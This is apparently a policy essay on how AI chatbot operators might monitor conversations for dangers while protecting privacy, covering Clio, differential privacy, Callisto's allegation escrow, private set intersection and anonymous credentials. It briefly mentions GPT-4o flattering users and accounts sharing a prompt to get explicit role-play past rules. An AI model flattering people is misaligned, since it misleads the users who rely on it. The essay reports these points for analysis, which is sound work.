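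The slow decline also appears only when the Hamas article is left out, so the sudden drop is the more convincing result. Even for the sudden drop, Penney had no true control group, because the surveillance could have affected everyone. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

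Penney's study built on Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's study of Google searches, which also used the Homeland Security list and asked independent raters how sensitive each term was. They found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by 5% after the disclosures. Their data came from Google Trends, which reports relative popularity instead of the number of searches, so it is a less direct measure than Wikipedia's page counts. Together, the studies make a modest chilling effect fairly plausible. But they measured the response to a government scandal that was in the news for weeks, and far fewer people would notice a new paragraph in a chatbot's privacy notice.

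Singapore's experience suggests that people may tolerate a broken promise, though many may have felt they had no choice. By the end of April 2021, only 1,155 of TraceTogether's 4.9 million users had asked to leave, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (Balakrishnan, 2021). Enrolment had risen to about 92% of people over the age of six. But the government had said the programme would soon be compulsory in public places, as Must Share News' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* notes. People who lost trust in the programme could also leave the device at home without asking to leave.

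### Whether people in distress would stay silent

Nobody has to confide in a chatbot, so unhappy users could leave more easily than Singaporeans could. Christakis cites research finding that people tell chatbots intimate things at least as readily as they tell other people, because they feel anonymous and expect less judgment. A monitor that might identify and judge them could weaken both reasons for confiding.

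People who worry about privacy don't consistently protect themselves when they chat. In a Canadian poll from August 2025, 83% of respondents were worried about AI and their privacy (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*). Many users also misunderstand what companies do with their chats, and monitoring can't deter people who don't know about it. Monitoring may therefore have little effect until a well-publicised arrest, after which the effect may be quite large.

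If one in 1,000 of a service's 100 million users is seriously considering suicide, a 5% fall in how many of them mention it would mean that 5,000 people no longer tell the assistant. The 5% comes from searches about terrorism, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. Some of the 5,000 would talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which might well be better for them. But people who fear the police, a custody hearing or losing a professional licence may tell nobody.

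OpenAI had a related worry when it made its decision on the Tumbler Ridge account. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026), two policy researchers at McGill University, describe the company's argument that police who turned up unannounced could harm young people. They consider the argument not entirely unreasonable, but think a company shouldn't make that judgment alone.

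The prospect of function creep can do harm even if the system never expands. A suicidal user has nothing to fear from a system that links only accounts threatening murder, but if they expect the operator to include suicidal people next year, they have a reason to keep quiet now.

### What each safeguard blocks

| Safeguard | Routes it mainly blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A law that lists the permitted purposes and overrides other laws | New categories, new recipients, compelled access | Legislators can extend the list |
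| Deletion dates | Longer retention, and compelled access to old records | A court can order the operator to stop deleting |
| Separate custody of the data | New categories and new recipients | A court can order the custodian to hand it over |
| Independent audit | None directly, but it can expose changes on all five | It usually finds them afterwards |
| Notice to the people affected | Lower thresholds, new recipients | The operator may have to delay it |
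| Appeal | Lower thresholds | People can't appeal if they don't know about a decision |
| Published error counts | Lower thresholds, new categories | Some errors never come to light |

Of these, only a law can rule out compelled access while the data still exists. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, doubts that legislation helps much. She told Osman that once governments can demand personal information, they will always find a reason to. The Australian act is evidence that a strict law can work, at least for data that few people wanted. But a law may not apply abroad. Western Australia's auditor noted that the American company hosting SafeWA could have to disclose data to foreign authorities, though this was unlikely. Most large AI operators are American, so a Canadian statute might not stop an American court from ordering them to disclose data.

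Deletion is more reliable, since nobody can demand records that no longer exist, but a court can block it. In May 2025, an American court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, although the suit was about OpenAI's conduct rather than theirs. The order remained in force until that September. An operator should therefore avoid storing what it doesn't need, and delete risk scores no later than the text they are based on.

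Storing data outside the organization that wants to use it can make broad searches difficult. In Singapore, users kept most of the data on their own phones, so the police had to ask people for their devices one at a time. An AI operator could give its list of banned users to an outside body that reports only whether a new account matches someone on the list. Sales staff then couldn't browse the list, and the operator couldn't add a category without the outside body's agreement.

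Audits matter because new uses often aren't admitted until an outsider asks. A parliamentary question revealed the new use of TraceTogether data, and an auditor's questions revealed the new use of SafeWA data. The auditor also found that the health department wasn't checking its access logs for misuse. Owen and Hayes want an independent regulator to know how AI companies flag conversations and when they contact the police, which would make it harder for a company to hide that it had lowered its threshold.

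Christakis proposes that operators, where feasible, tell users when their conversations are escalated for review, or give them a log of the kinds of access. Users who learned that someone had read a harmless chat would complain, and operators could tell from the complaints that the threshold for review had fallen too low. An appeal can then correct the mistake in a particular user's case. A user who appeals a link between accounts needs to know roughly why the operator made it, because "you are the same person as a banned user" is nearly impossible to rebut without knowing whether the evidence was a shared device or a shared surname.

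Published error counts would counteract a problem that Canadian critics see in Bill C-34. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, argues in an article for the Epoch Times that unclear duties and large fines will push companies to send false positives to the police. He overstates the case somewhat, because the bill doesn't require companies to report anyone, but the incentive he describes is real. Banks, which face similar incentives, file many reports that lead nowhere. If AI companies had to publish how many of their referrals were about harmless people, reporting too much would at least cause them some embarrassment.

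### A sealed lane for sensitive conversations

In March 2026, Christakis proposed a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. A user could choose a clearly labelled part of the service where the company wouldn't train models on chats or use them for advertising. The company would keep these chats only for a strictly limited time and wouldn't let what it learned from them affect the user's other chats. It would also keep human review to a minimum and use encryption to restrict what its own staff could see. Christakis doesn't prescribe one technical design and accepts that his recommendations need testing.

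Sealed Mode would prevent chats from being kept longer or shared with most new recipients, and it would leave less for a court to demand. It would also ease fears of function creep, because encryption would limit what a future manager could do with the chats even if the company's policy changed.

One objection to Sealed Mode is that someone planning a murder would choose it too. Christakis intends his recommendations to preserve safety monitoring, so an operator could still automatically check each sealed conversation and exclude it only from comparison with other accounts. That would protect a depressed user quite well, but if a woman described her former partner's threats in Sealed Mode, no system could connect them with his questions about when her shift ends. She might reasonably accept that limit to be able to talk freely, provided the service told her about it before she began.

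## Can a service learn from many users without identifying any of them?

If an operator never compared conversations, it would miss dangers that affect many people at once, such as a bad batch of diet pills. To notice them, it needs to know what many people are saying but not who they are. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to give its staff this kind of overview. Google has since developed versions with a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

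### How Clio works

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software turns the answers into embeddings and sorts them into groups with similar meanings.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
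4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could still identify someone.

Staff see only the descriptions and the size of each group. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so an operator could afford to repeat it often.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include anything that could identify a business with 15 employees. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the original texts contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the answers from the first step and none of the final descriptions. The scoring was done by a model that had been right 98% of the time on a separate set of difficult examples. Finding no leaks in the final descriptions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because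 5,000 conversations produce far fewer descriptions.

Clio also has to describe conversations correctly. When the researchers gave it 19,476 made-up conversations, it assigned 94% to the right broad topic. The figure was 84% for made-up conversations about harmful subjects, although the researchers think the lower quality of those examples explains part of the gap.

### Safety runs that lead back to accounts

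Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and banned them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.

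For these safety runs, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Clio works like an opinion survey when it is used for research, but in a safety run it compares content across accounts and then identifies their owners, much as a cross-account monitor could. The reassuring results of the privacy test don't apply to safety runs.

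Tamkin and colleagues are open about this difference, and say that Anthropic doesn't punish anyone automatically because of a Clio group. But in a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises to anonymise information when it uses Clio "for research purposes" or to study how people use its products in aggregate. A user reading quickly could easily take that as a promise about every use.

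Research can also lead to enforcement. In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), when aggregated results reveal rule-breaking, the company passes them to its safety team. Those results don't identify anyone, but the team could look for the same pattern in a safety run, which can identify users.

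### How well the protections hold

Minimum group sizes protect people because a description of hundreds of users reveals little about any one of them. But readers can use totals to work out figures that an operator has suppressed. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations. If the published figures rate users' frustration as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%, readers can infer that it was "high" in the one remaining conversation.

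Before releasing the three studies, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. They couldn't, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report a more worrying result in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on real, public conversations, to which they added made-up patients. The attacker knew a few facts about a patient, such as age, gender and a symptom, and could put conversations into the pool. When Clio ran on Claude models and the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack revealed the illness of about 26% of patients in a pool of 1,000 conversations and 2% in a pool of 100,000. The attacker made no guess about the other patients, and every guess was correct.

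Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers such an attack extremely difficult, because an outsider wouldn't know when the company was taking its sample and the sample would miss most planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know more about a study than Anthropic assumes. Large-scale planting is also conceivable, given the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic says its competitors used to copy Claude.

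One of the three researchers works at Google and helped build a competing system, but the experiment is still a fair objection to relying on a model to follow instructions to remove private details. The danger to an ordinary user is probably small, but nobody can say exactly how small because Clio's protections set no mathematical limit on what it might reveal.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one particular person from the results of an analysis. It requires the results to be almost equally likely whether or not that person's data is included, which the software achieves by adding random noise.

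Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that are identical except that one includes a certain person and the other doesn't. Let *M* be the analysis, and *E* any result or set of results it might produce. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every *E*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Here exp(ε) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power ε. A smaller privacy parameter ε gives stronger protection. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and it can be zero.

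Suppose ε is 1, δ is zero, and an alarm would sound with probability 0.001 without a given person's data. With that person's data, the probability is at most 2.718 × 0.001, or about 0.0027. An observer who hears the alarm therefore learns very little about whether that person was involved.

A simple alarm reaches this limit exactly. The operator counts how many people mention a certain poison, counting each person at most once, and adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution. This distribution is a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. For ε = 1, the random number is usually between −2 and 2. The alarm sounds if the result is above 6.2.

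| People who mention the poison | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 40 | Almost 100% |

The alarm is nearly useless for finding one poisoner but very good at detecting widespread interest in the poison. Better software could not fix this, because the guarantee protects everyone equally, and a system that reliably singled out an attacker could also single out a patient. The guarantee also gives small conspiracies much of the same protection. If five accounts each asked about one step of a chemical synthesis, an alarm with these settings would probably not go off. The operator could lower the threshold, but then the alarm would go off more often when nobody had asked.

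The diet pills are a much easier case. If reports of a racing heart rise from 40 to 120 in a week, noise of one or two reports hardly obscures the increase.

Two details can weaken the guarantee considerably. First, privacy parameters add up when an operator analyses the same people repeatedly. Seven daily alarms with ε = 1 give a total of 7, and the resulting limit of exp(7), or about 1,100, is too high to offer much protection. Second, the guarantee may cover one conversation instead of one person. Someone with five conversations in the data would then have a limit of exp(5), or about 148, instead of 2.7.

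### What the guarantee costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the first system of Clio's kind with a differential privacy guarantee. The system adds noise when it forms groups, counts their members and counts the keywords in each group. It gives no description of a group whose noisy size is too small. For the other groups, a model writes descriptions from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations, so the guarantee holds even if the model fails to follow its instructions about private details.

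Stricter privacy makes the descriptions less informative, however. When Liu and colleagues went from their loosest privacy setting to their strictest, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that Urania recovered fell from 72% to 8%. Even the strictest setting had parameters totaling at least 4, which allows a factor of about 55. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the version without a guarantee grouped the question under Russian language support, while Urania grouped it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". That label would not help an operator find a scam aimed at Russian speakers.

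Urania also protects only single conversations. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of everything a user writes as an open problem.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Urania, loses detail more gradually. Instead of using embeddings, it counts keywords, adds noise to the counts, keeps the common keywords and prompts a model to propose topics from them. With stricter privacy, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader, whereas Urania's groups become partly random. In the extreme case, no keywords survive and the model guesses what people might talk about.

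Very large samples help too, because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. Their total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could make an event with probability 0.001 only about 4% more likely. They also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, which still left about 800 groups. At that ε, the noise in a single count would typically be in the tens, enough to hide a ring of five accounts but hardly affect a trend involving thousands.

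These guarantees apply to what the system publishes, but the operator may still hold every conversation and read it for other reasons. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that largely prevents this for data from people's devices. The device encrypts the data before sending it. Only approved programs can obtain the key, and they run in a sealed part of the processor that the operator can't inspect. Outsiders can check which programs are approved in a public log. The timing of the computation, for example, could still leak some information, and users have to trust the maker of the processor.

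In an example from slides published by USENIX (2026), an association for computing researchers, the system analyzes voice transcripts. It releases common subjects such as business meetings but withholds a lone report of meeting an alien. It would also withhold a lone report of a planned murder. The operator couldn't switch off the protections for a safety run on that data, although Anthropic can do so with Clio.

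### Sending the lesson to each conversation

Once an operator has found a widespread danger, it can describe the warning signs and apply them within each conversation separately. Suppose several hundred people ask about letters from a law firm that offers to recover money they lost to fraud, and every letter demands a fee in gift cards. Staff could add a short description of the scam, with nothing about the victims, to the assistant's standing instructions. When someone else pastes in such a letter, the assistant can explain why it looks like a fraud. It needs only that user's message and the description, so conversations stay isolated from each other.

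An operator can also learn from a single past incident. If the reporting on Tumbler Ridge is right, the attacker told ChatGPT about her earlier ban and got advice on avoiding another. An operator could use invented examples to train a monitor to recognize when a user says they lost an account over violence and asks how to avoid detection. The monitor would need only the current conversation. But a minimum group size can't protect the people in a single incident, so staff would have to remove identifying details themselves.

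Clio has already produced lessons of this kind. Tamkin and colleagues compared its groups of conversations with results from Anthropic's safety classifiers, which assess conversations one at a time. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications and Dungeons & Dragons players who discussed how much damage their characters could do. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Correcting such mistakes makes a single-conversation monitor better and fairer without investigating the users. Willison, in *Clio*, quotes a team member who explained that topics found with Clio can be used to create artificial training data without using the conversations themselves.

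This approach works especially well for finding faults in the model. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes examining only an assistant's replies to detect risk factors for psychological harm. It recommends testing the detectors on artificial conversations and other outside data, so that staff don't routinely have to read users' chats. It also warns against using a detection to judge a particular user. A detector like this could have helped OpenAI notice sooner that GPT-4o had started flattering people.

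| Danger | What an operator can learn from many users or a past case | How it can use the lesson in one conversation | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scam | The usual story and demands | The assistant warns someone who describes the same thing | The first victims, and scams that affect few people |
| A dangerous product | An unusual rise in one symptom | After a regulator confirms the danger, the assistant tells users to stop taking the product | Rare side effects |
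| A fault in the model | Bad replies to many different people | The operator corrects the model or blocks such replies | Faults that nobody thought to look for |
| An attack split among accounts | Steps that attackers often take | The assistant becomes more careful with those steps | Steps that look harmless |
| A man looking for a former partner | Questions that stalkers often ask | The assistant declines to work out where she will be | That she has said she is afraid of him |

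A wrong lesson affects every user. Anthropic warns researchers that its group descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. If a study asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing is wrong. Someone could also plant false complaints about a safe pill, leading the assistant to frighten everyone who takes it. An operator should therefore confirm a lesson with evidence from outside the conversations before using it widely. The response should also be mild, because a pattern that fits many scam victims or stalkers will fit many other people too.

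### Why this doesn't help the woman whose former partner is looking for her

Learned patterns could help the assistant give user A better advice about her safety and recognise that user B's questions resemble those of stalkers. But it couldn't tell A that someone had asked about her.

The case is dangerous because the man A fears is the man who wants to know where she will be. This is a fact about two particular people, and the methods that protect privacy remove it. Clio's first step leaves out their names, and its minimum group size would discard a group of two. With the settings above, the differentially private alarm would have only a 0.74% chance of sounding if both conversations counted towards it, and even then it wouldn't identify either conversation. To warn A, an operator would need a system that can match two individual conversations.

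## Can signals be matched while the accounts behind them stay hidden?

Two people's reports can be matched without letting anyone read the reports that don't match. The simplest way is to use a trusted go-between. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed an "allegation escrow", in which a victim of sexual harassment could leave a complaint with an independent agent, who would keep it sealed until someone else complained about the same person.

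Many victims would support another person's complaint but won't make the first one, because a lone accuser is easier to disbelieve and to punish. Ayres and Unkovic compare them to hungry penguins at the edge of the ice, each waiting for another to jump in first in case there is a killer whale in the water. People who use an escrow may be the first to complain without knowing it, but they can be sure they won't be alone if the complaint goes forward.

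An escrow also makes matching complaints better evidence. People can't copy a sealed complaint they haven't seen, so two matching complaints are much closer to independent than two versions of one rumour, unless the complainants colluded.

The main drawback of an escrow is that some complaints stay sealed forever. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where 10% of victims would complain directly if there were no escrow. They assumed that 5% of those victims would use an escrow instead, as would 15% of the victims who would otherwise stay silent.

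| Students a professor harasses | Chance of an investigation without an escrow | Chance with an escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |

On average the chance rose from 27.3% to 31.2%, but nearly 75% of the sealed complaints were never matched. When the simulation required three complaints instead of two, 97.1% went unmatched. An escrow helps only where most victims stay silent. When 70% would otherwise have complained directly, the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations. These figures are only illustrative, because Ayres and Unkovic got their assumptions by informally asking professors and students.

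### Callisto

Callisto, an American non-profit, has run an escrow for victims of sexual assault since 2015. At first it worked through universities, which received the reports when two students named the same person. It later replaced the universities with a lawyer who advises the victims. Victims currently need a university email address to open an account. They enter the state where the assault happened, their own contact details, and the perpetrator's phone number, email address or social media handle. If two entries match, a lawyer checks the match, then contacts each victim separately.

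The lawyer explains the options, and the victims decide what to do. Callisto doesn't notify the police or the university. Doleac (2026) argues in *A Terrible Human Problem* that learning about a match can change a victim's decision, because independent reports make each other more credible and because reporting might stop a repeat offender.

According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, about 30% of completed records went into the escrow. That year 15% of entries matched, compared with 10% since the launch. Callisto published these percentages without the number of entries, so they could represent very few people. Callisto says a later two-year pilot also had a 15% match rate. DLaw Group, a law firm, gives a much lower figure on its web page *Callisto*, about one in 40 survivors who used the matching system, but doesn't explain the difference.

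Low match rates are unsurprising when few victims take part. If a perpetrator has five other victims and each has a 3% chance of making an entry, a new entry has about a 14% chance of matching one of theirs (1 − 0.97⁵). An escrow also can't match the victim of someone who attacks only once. Callisto estimated that repeat offenders commit 90% of college assaults, but researchers dispute how common such offenders are.

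Callisto also found that survivors who visited its website were six times as likely to report an assault as survivors who didn't. This wasn't a controlled trial, and people who look up a reporting website are probably already more inclined to report. Callisto hasn't shown how many assaults the system prevented, which would be extremely hard to measure.

Callisto's *Our Impact* reports that the service has been open to every college in the United States since autumn 2023 and that survivors in 49 states have opened accounts. Some matches involved three or more survivors, or survivors on opposite coasts, who would otherwise have had little chance of finding one another. But Callisto nearly closed for lack of money, and for a time nobody could make new entries. Unreliable funding is a serious weakness because an escrow may need to keep running for years before a second victim comes forward.

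### A secret that takes two people to open

Victims who use a simple escrow have to trust the agent not to look inside. Callisto uses cryptography so that its staff can't look, even if a court orders them to. Its main tool is threshold secret sharing, which divides a secret into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them.

Suppose the secret is 42, and it takes two pieces to recover it. Choose a random number, say 17, and draw the line

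*y* = 42 + 17*x*.

The secret is the height of the line where *x* is 0. One person receives the height at *x* = 1, which is 59, and another the height at *x* = 2, which is 76. Together they can recover the secret:

2 × 59 − 76 = 42.

This works for any slope *a* and secret *s*, because 2(*s* + *a*) − (*s* + 2*a*) = *s*.

With ordinary arithmetic, a single share can reveal something about the secret. If everyone knows that the slope is a positive whole number, a share of 59 shows that the secret is below 59. To prevent this, the software does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. If the prime is 101, a share of 59 could come from a secret of 42 and a slope of 17, or from a secret of 90 and a slope of 70, since 90 + 70 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 59. Exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 100, so if the slope is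 random, all 101 secrets are equally likely.

To require three shares to recover the secret, the software uses a curve with an *x*² term instead of a line, because many such curves pass through any two points. The same approach works for any larger number of shares.

Normally, one person draws the line and hands out the shares. Callisto's users have never met, so they need a way to put their shares on the same line without talking to one another. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe how the software does this:

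1. The victim's computer and a Callisto key server together turn the perpetrator's phone number into a long, random-looking value. The server contributes a secret key but never sees the phone number.
2. The victim's computer uses this value to calculate a line and a matching tag. Anyone who enters the same phone number gets the same line and tag.
3. The victim's account number determines which point on the line becomes the victim's share. Someone who reports the same man twice from one account produces the same point twice, which reveals nothing new.
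4. The computer encrypts the report so that opening it requires the secret where *x* is 0. It sends Callisto the encrypted report, the encrypted share and the tag.
5. Callisto's database periodically looks for equal tags. When it finds two, the victims' lawyers can decrypt the two shares, recover the secret and open both reports.

The database can therefore find a match without containing readable names. Callisto has no key to the reports, so it can't decrypt them if it receives a subpoena, and after a match the lawyers can invoke lawyer-client confidentiality. This is fairly strong protection against the kind of compelled access that Singapore's contact-tracing programme was subject to.

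The weak point is the key server. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a thief who had both the database and the secret key could try every number. At a million numbers a second, that would take less than three hours. Callisto therefore splits the key between two servers and limits how fast anyone can send requests.

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing the job of matching allegations among several independent parties, so that victims needn't trust any one organisation. The system is secure as long as most of the parties are honest. It also requires users to register with an authority that knows who they are, which makes false accounts harder to open. Rajan and colleagues object that this authority would have a list of probable victims. They also think people find it easier to trust one organisation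 they can hold responsible than a group.

### Finding what two lists have in common

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Two AI companies could use it to find people both have banned for planning violence.

One method works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Suppose company P and company Q have both banned the owner of phone number 2 (a real number would be much longer). P chooses the secret power 3, Q chooses 5, and both keep only remainders after dividing by 23.

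P calculates 2³ = 8 and sends 8 to Q. Q raises 8 to the power 5 and divides by 23, leaving a remainder of 16. Q also calculates 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9, and sends 9 to P. P raises 9 to the power 3 and also gets a remainder of 16. The results match, so both companies have phone number 2 on their lists. If P has also banned phone number 3, that entry ends up as 12 and matches nothing on Q's list. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither company can feasibly work out the other's unmatched entries.

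The method hides what is on a list, but it can't check whether the entries belong there. If P added every phone number in the country to its list, it would learn everyone Q had banned. The companies would need a limit on list length, and probably an auditor.

### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan, which it never carried out, to use private set intersection to find known child abuse images among the photographs people uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple's design used a threshold version, which reveals the matches only if there are more than a set number of them.

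According to a technical document by Apple (2021), each iPhone would store an encrypted list of hashes of known images. When someone uploaded a photo, the phone would compare it with the list and attach an encrypted voucher containing the result and a small copy of the photo. The phone couldn't determine whether the photo had matched. Apple's servers couldn't open any vouchers until the account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches, and then could open only those for matching photos. An employee would look at the small copies before Apple disabled the account and reported it. The phone would also add dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches in accounts below the threshold.

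Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion. Its software had made three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photographs, but to be safe, Apple based its estimate on a much higher rate of one false match per million photographs.

Requiring several matches before flagging a library sharply reduces false flags. If each photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a library of 10,000 photographs has about a 1% chance of at least one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least two is about one in 20,000, and of at least three about one in six million. Among a billion such libraries, a threshold of one match would wrongly flag about 10 million, a threshold of three about 170, and a threshold of 30 almost certainly none.

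But errors in one person's photographs may not be independent. If someone takes 40 nearly identical pictures and one matches by mistake, the others may match too. Open Privacy objected that nobody outside Apple knew what was in the test photographs and that the software might not treat all kinds of pictures alike. Later that month, programmers extracted a version of the software from Apple's devices and made unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple answered that this wasn't the final version and that its servers would run a second check. Human review would also have caught many mistakes, so the error rate was probably not the plan's biggest problem.

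The more serious objection was that the same system could search for anything. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), security researchers and EFF feared that governments would use it for mass surveillance. The encryption added to this problem because users couldn't read the list on their own phones. Apple promised to include only hashes supplied by child safety organisations under at least two governments, and to let auditors check this. Educated Guesswork describes the rule as a response to fears that someone would force Apple to add other content. The rule would have stopped one government from acting alone, but two governments might want the same picture banned, and a later law could require Apple to drop the rule.

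Apple soon paused the plan, which frustrated child safety campaigners and relieved digital rights activists, as The Stack reports. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In a letter explaining the decision to Heat Initiative, a group that campaigns against child sexual abuse, Apple (2023) concluded that the plan wasn't practical without "imperiling the security and privacy of our users", as quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023). Apple also worried that the scanning would lead to searches for other kinds of content. It had largely solved how to hide innocent pictures, but it had no technical way to guarantee what it would search for in future.

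### Refusing a banned person without learning their name

An operator that has banned someone for planning violence could use anonymous credentials to recognise that person later without learning their name. These credentials, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s, let people prove something about themselves without revealing who they are.

In one design, the user's phone generates a secret number. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, checks the user's passport, makes sure the user doesn't already have a credential, and signs the number without seeing it. When the user opens an account, the phone combines the number with the name of the service to produce a code. It also proves that the code comes from a signed number, without revealing the number.

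A person always produces the same code at one service and a different code at every other service. The operator can ban the code and refuse anyone who presents it again. The operator doesn't learn the person's name, and the issuer doesn't learn which services the person uses.

However, this design links all of a person's accounts at a service, including any they have good reason to keep separate. In 2007, Patrick Tsang and colleagues proposed a design that avoids this. Every login produces a different code, and users prove that none of the codes on the ban list is theirs. The proof takes longer as the list grows. If each entry took a thousandth of a second, checking a list of 11.4 million entries, the number of bans Anthropic made in six months, would take more than three hours. A list restricted to people who had planned violence would be much more practical.

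Simpler credentials of this kind are already widely used. Since 2022, iPhones have been able to give websites an anonymous token as evidence that a real device is visiting, and an internet standard for such tokens, Privacy Pass, followed in 2024. But each token works only once and can't be connected to another, so a website can't use them to recognise someone it has banned. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and gives them a credential that services can use to limit each person to one account. Privacy regulators in several countries have restricted World, partly because of the scans.

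A credential of this kind might have kept Jesse Van Rootselaar from opening a second ChatGPT account after her ban, unless she had borrowed someone else's phone. But an operator that didn't know her name couldn't have given it to the police. Some designs let a trustee reveal a user's identity in an emergency. The user's anonymity then depends on the trustee and on any court that can order the trustee to act.

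### What these methods could do for users A and B

User A fears her former partner, and user B is asking when A's shift ends. An escrow like Callisto's could match A with another woman who had named the same man, which might give her evidence and support. It couldn't match her report with B's questions, because B hasn't reported anyone. If the man has threatened only A, her report would stay sealed for good.

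In a different design that an operator could try, A would choose to deposit a sealed warning under B's phone number. Whenever a user seemed to be working out a private person's movements, a classifier would deposit a sealed signal under that user's own phone number. If B had registered with the number that A knows, A's warning would match any signal about B, and an employee could then read both conversations.

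Suppose 50,000 people deposit warnings about someone who uses the service, and the classifier flags one user in 1,000. If the warnings and flags were unrelated, about 50 would match by chance. The real number would be higher, because people who have just separated have innocent reasons to ask where their former partner will be. Still, employees could read a few hundred pairs, and the operator wouldn't need an index of everyone mentioned in every chat.

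This design works only if A knows about the escrow and decides to use it, and if B gave the operator his usual number. Otherwise the software has to work from the names in their chats, which are often common or incomplete. A difference of one letter produces a completely different tag, so "Dan" wouldn't match "Daniel". Rajan and colleagues accept only phone numbers, email addresses and social media links because these are relatively unambiguous.

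Cryptographers have developed ways to match entries that are similar but not identical. These could handle a spelling mistake, but someone would have to decide how similar two entries must be to count as a match. A loose setting would bring back the false matches that come from comparing everyone's conversations, and encryption would not correct them.

Encryption would also hide less from an AI company than it hides from Callisto. Callisto's users encrypt their reports before sending them, but an assistant normally has to read a message to answer it, so the company already has both conversations. Sealed signals would mostly restrict what the company's employees could search for, especially if an outside body held one of the keys. They would be more useful if A and B used assistants from different companies. Private set intersection could then find the phone number they had in common without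 either company giving the other its list.

Delay is another problem. Callisto searches its database for matches periodically, and a lawyer checks each match before contacting anyone. That delay is reasonable for victims who wait an average of 11 months to report an assault, but B may be asking about a shift that ends tonight.

### False reports and the choice of what matches

A threshold of two offers little protection against someone with two accounts. Callisto's software gives each account a different point on the line, so that person can supply both shares. A man who wanted to harass his former wife could report her from two accounts and make an employee read her conversations. With the design for A and B, one false report might be enough if she had asked an innocent question that the classifier flagged.

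B could also use an escrow to find out whether A had reported him. He would open an account under another name, report himself, and wait. If someone contacted him about a match, he would know that another person had named him and could probably guess who. Ayres and Unkovic worried about this and suggested barring people from withdrawing a report for a year or two. That would discourage someone who is merely curious, but it would do little to deter a stalker using a false name.

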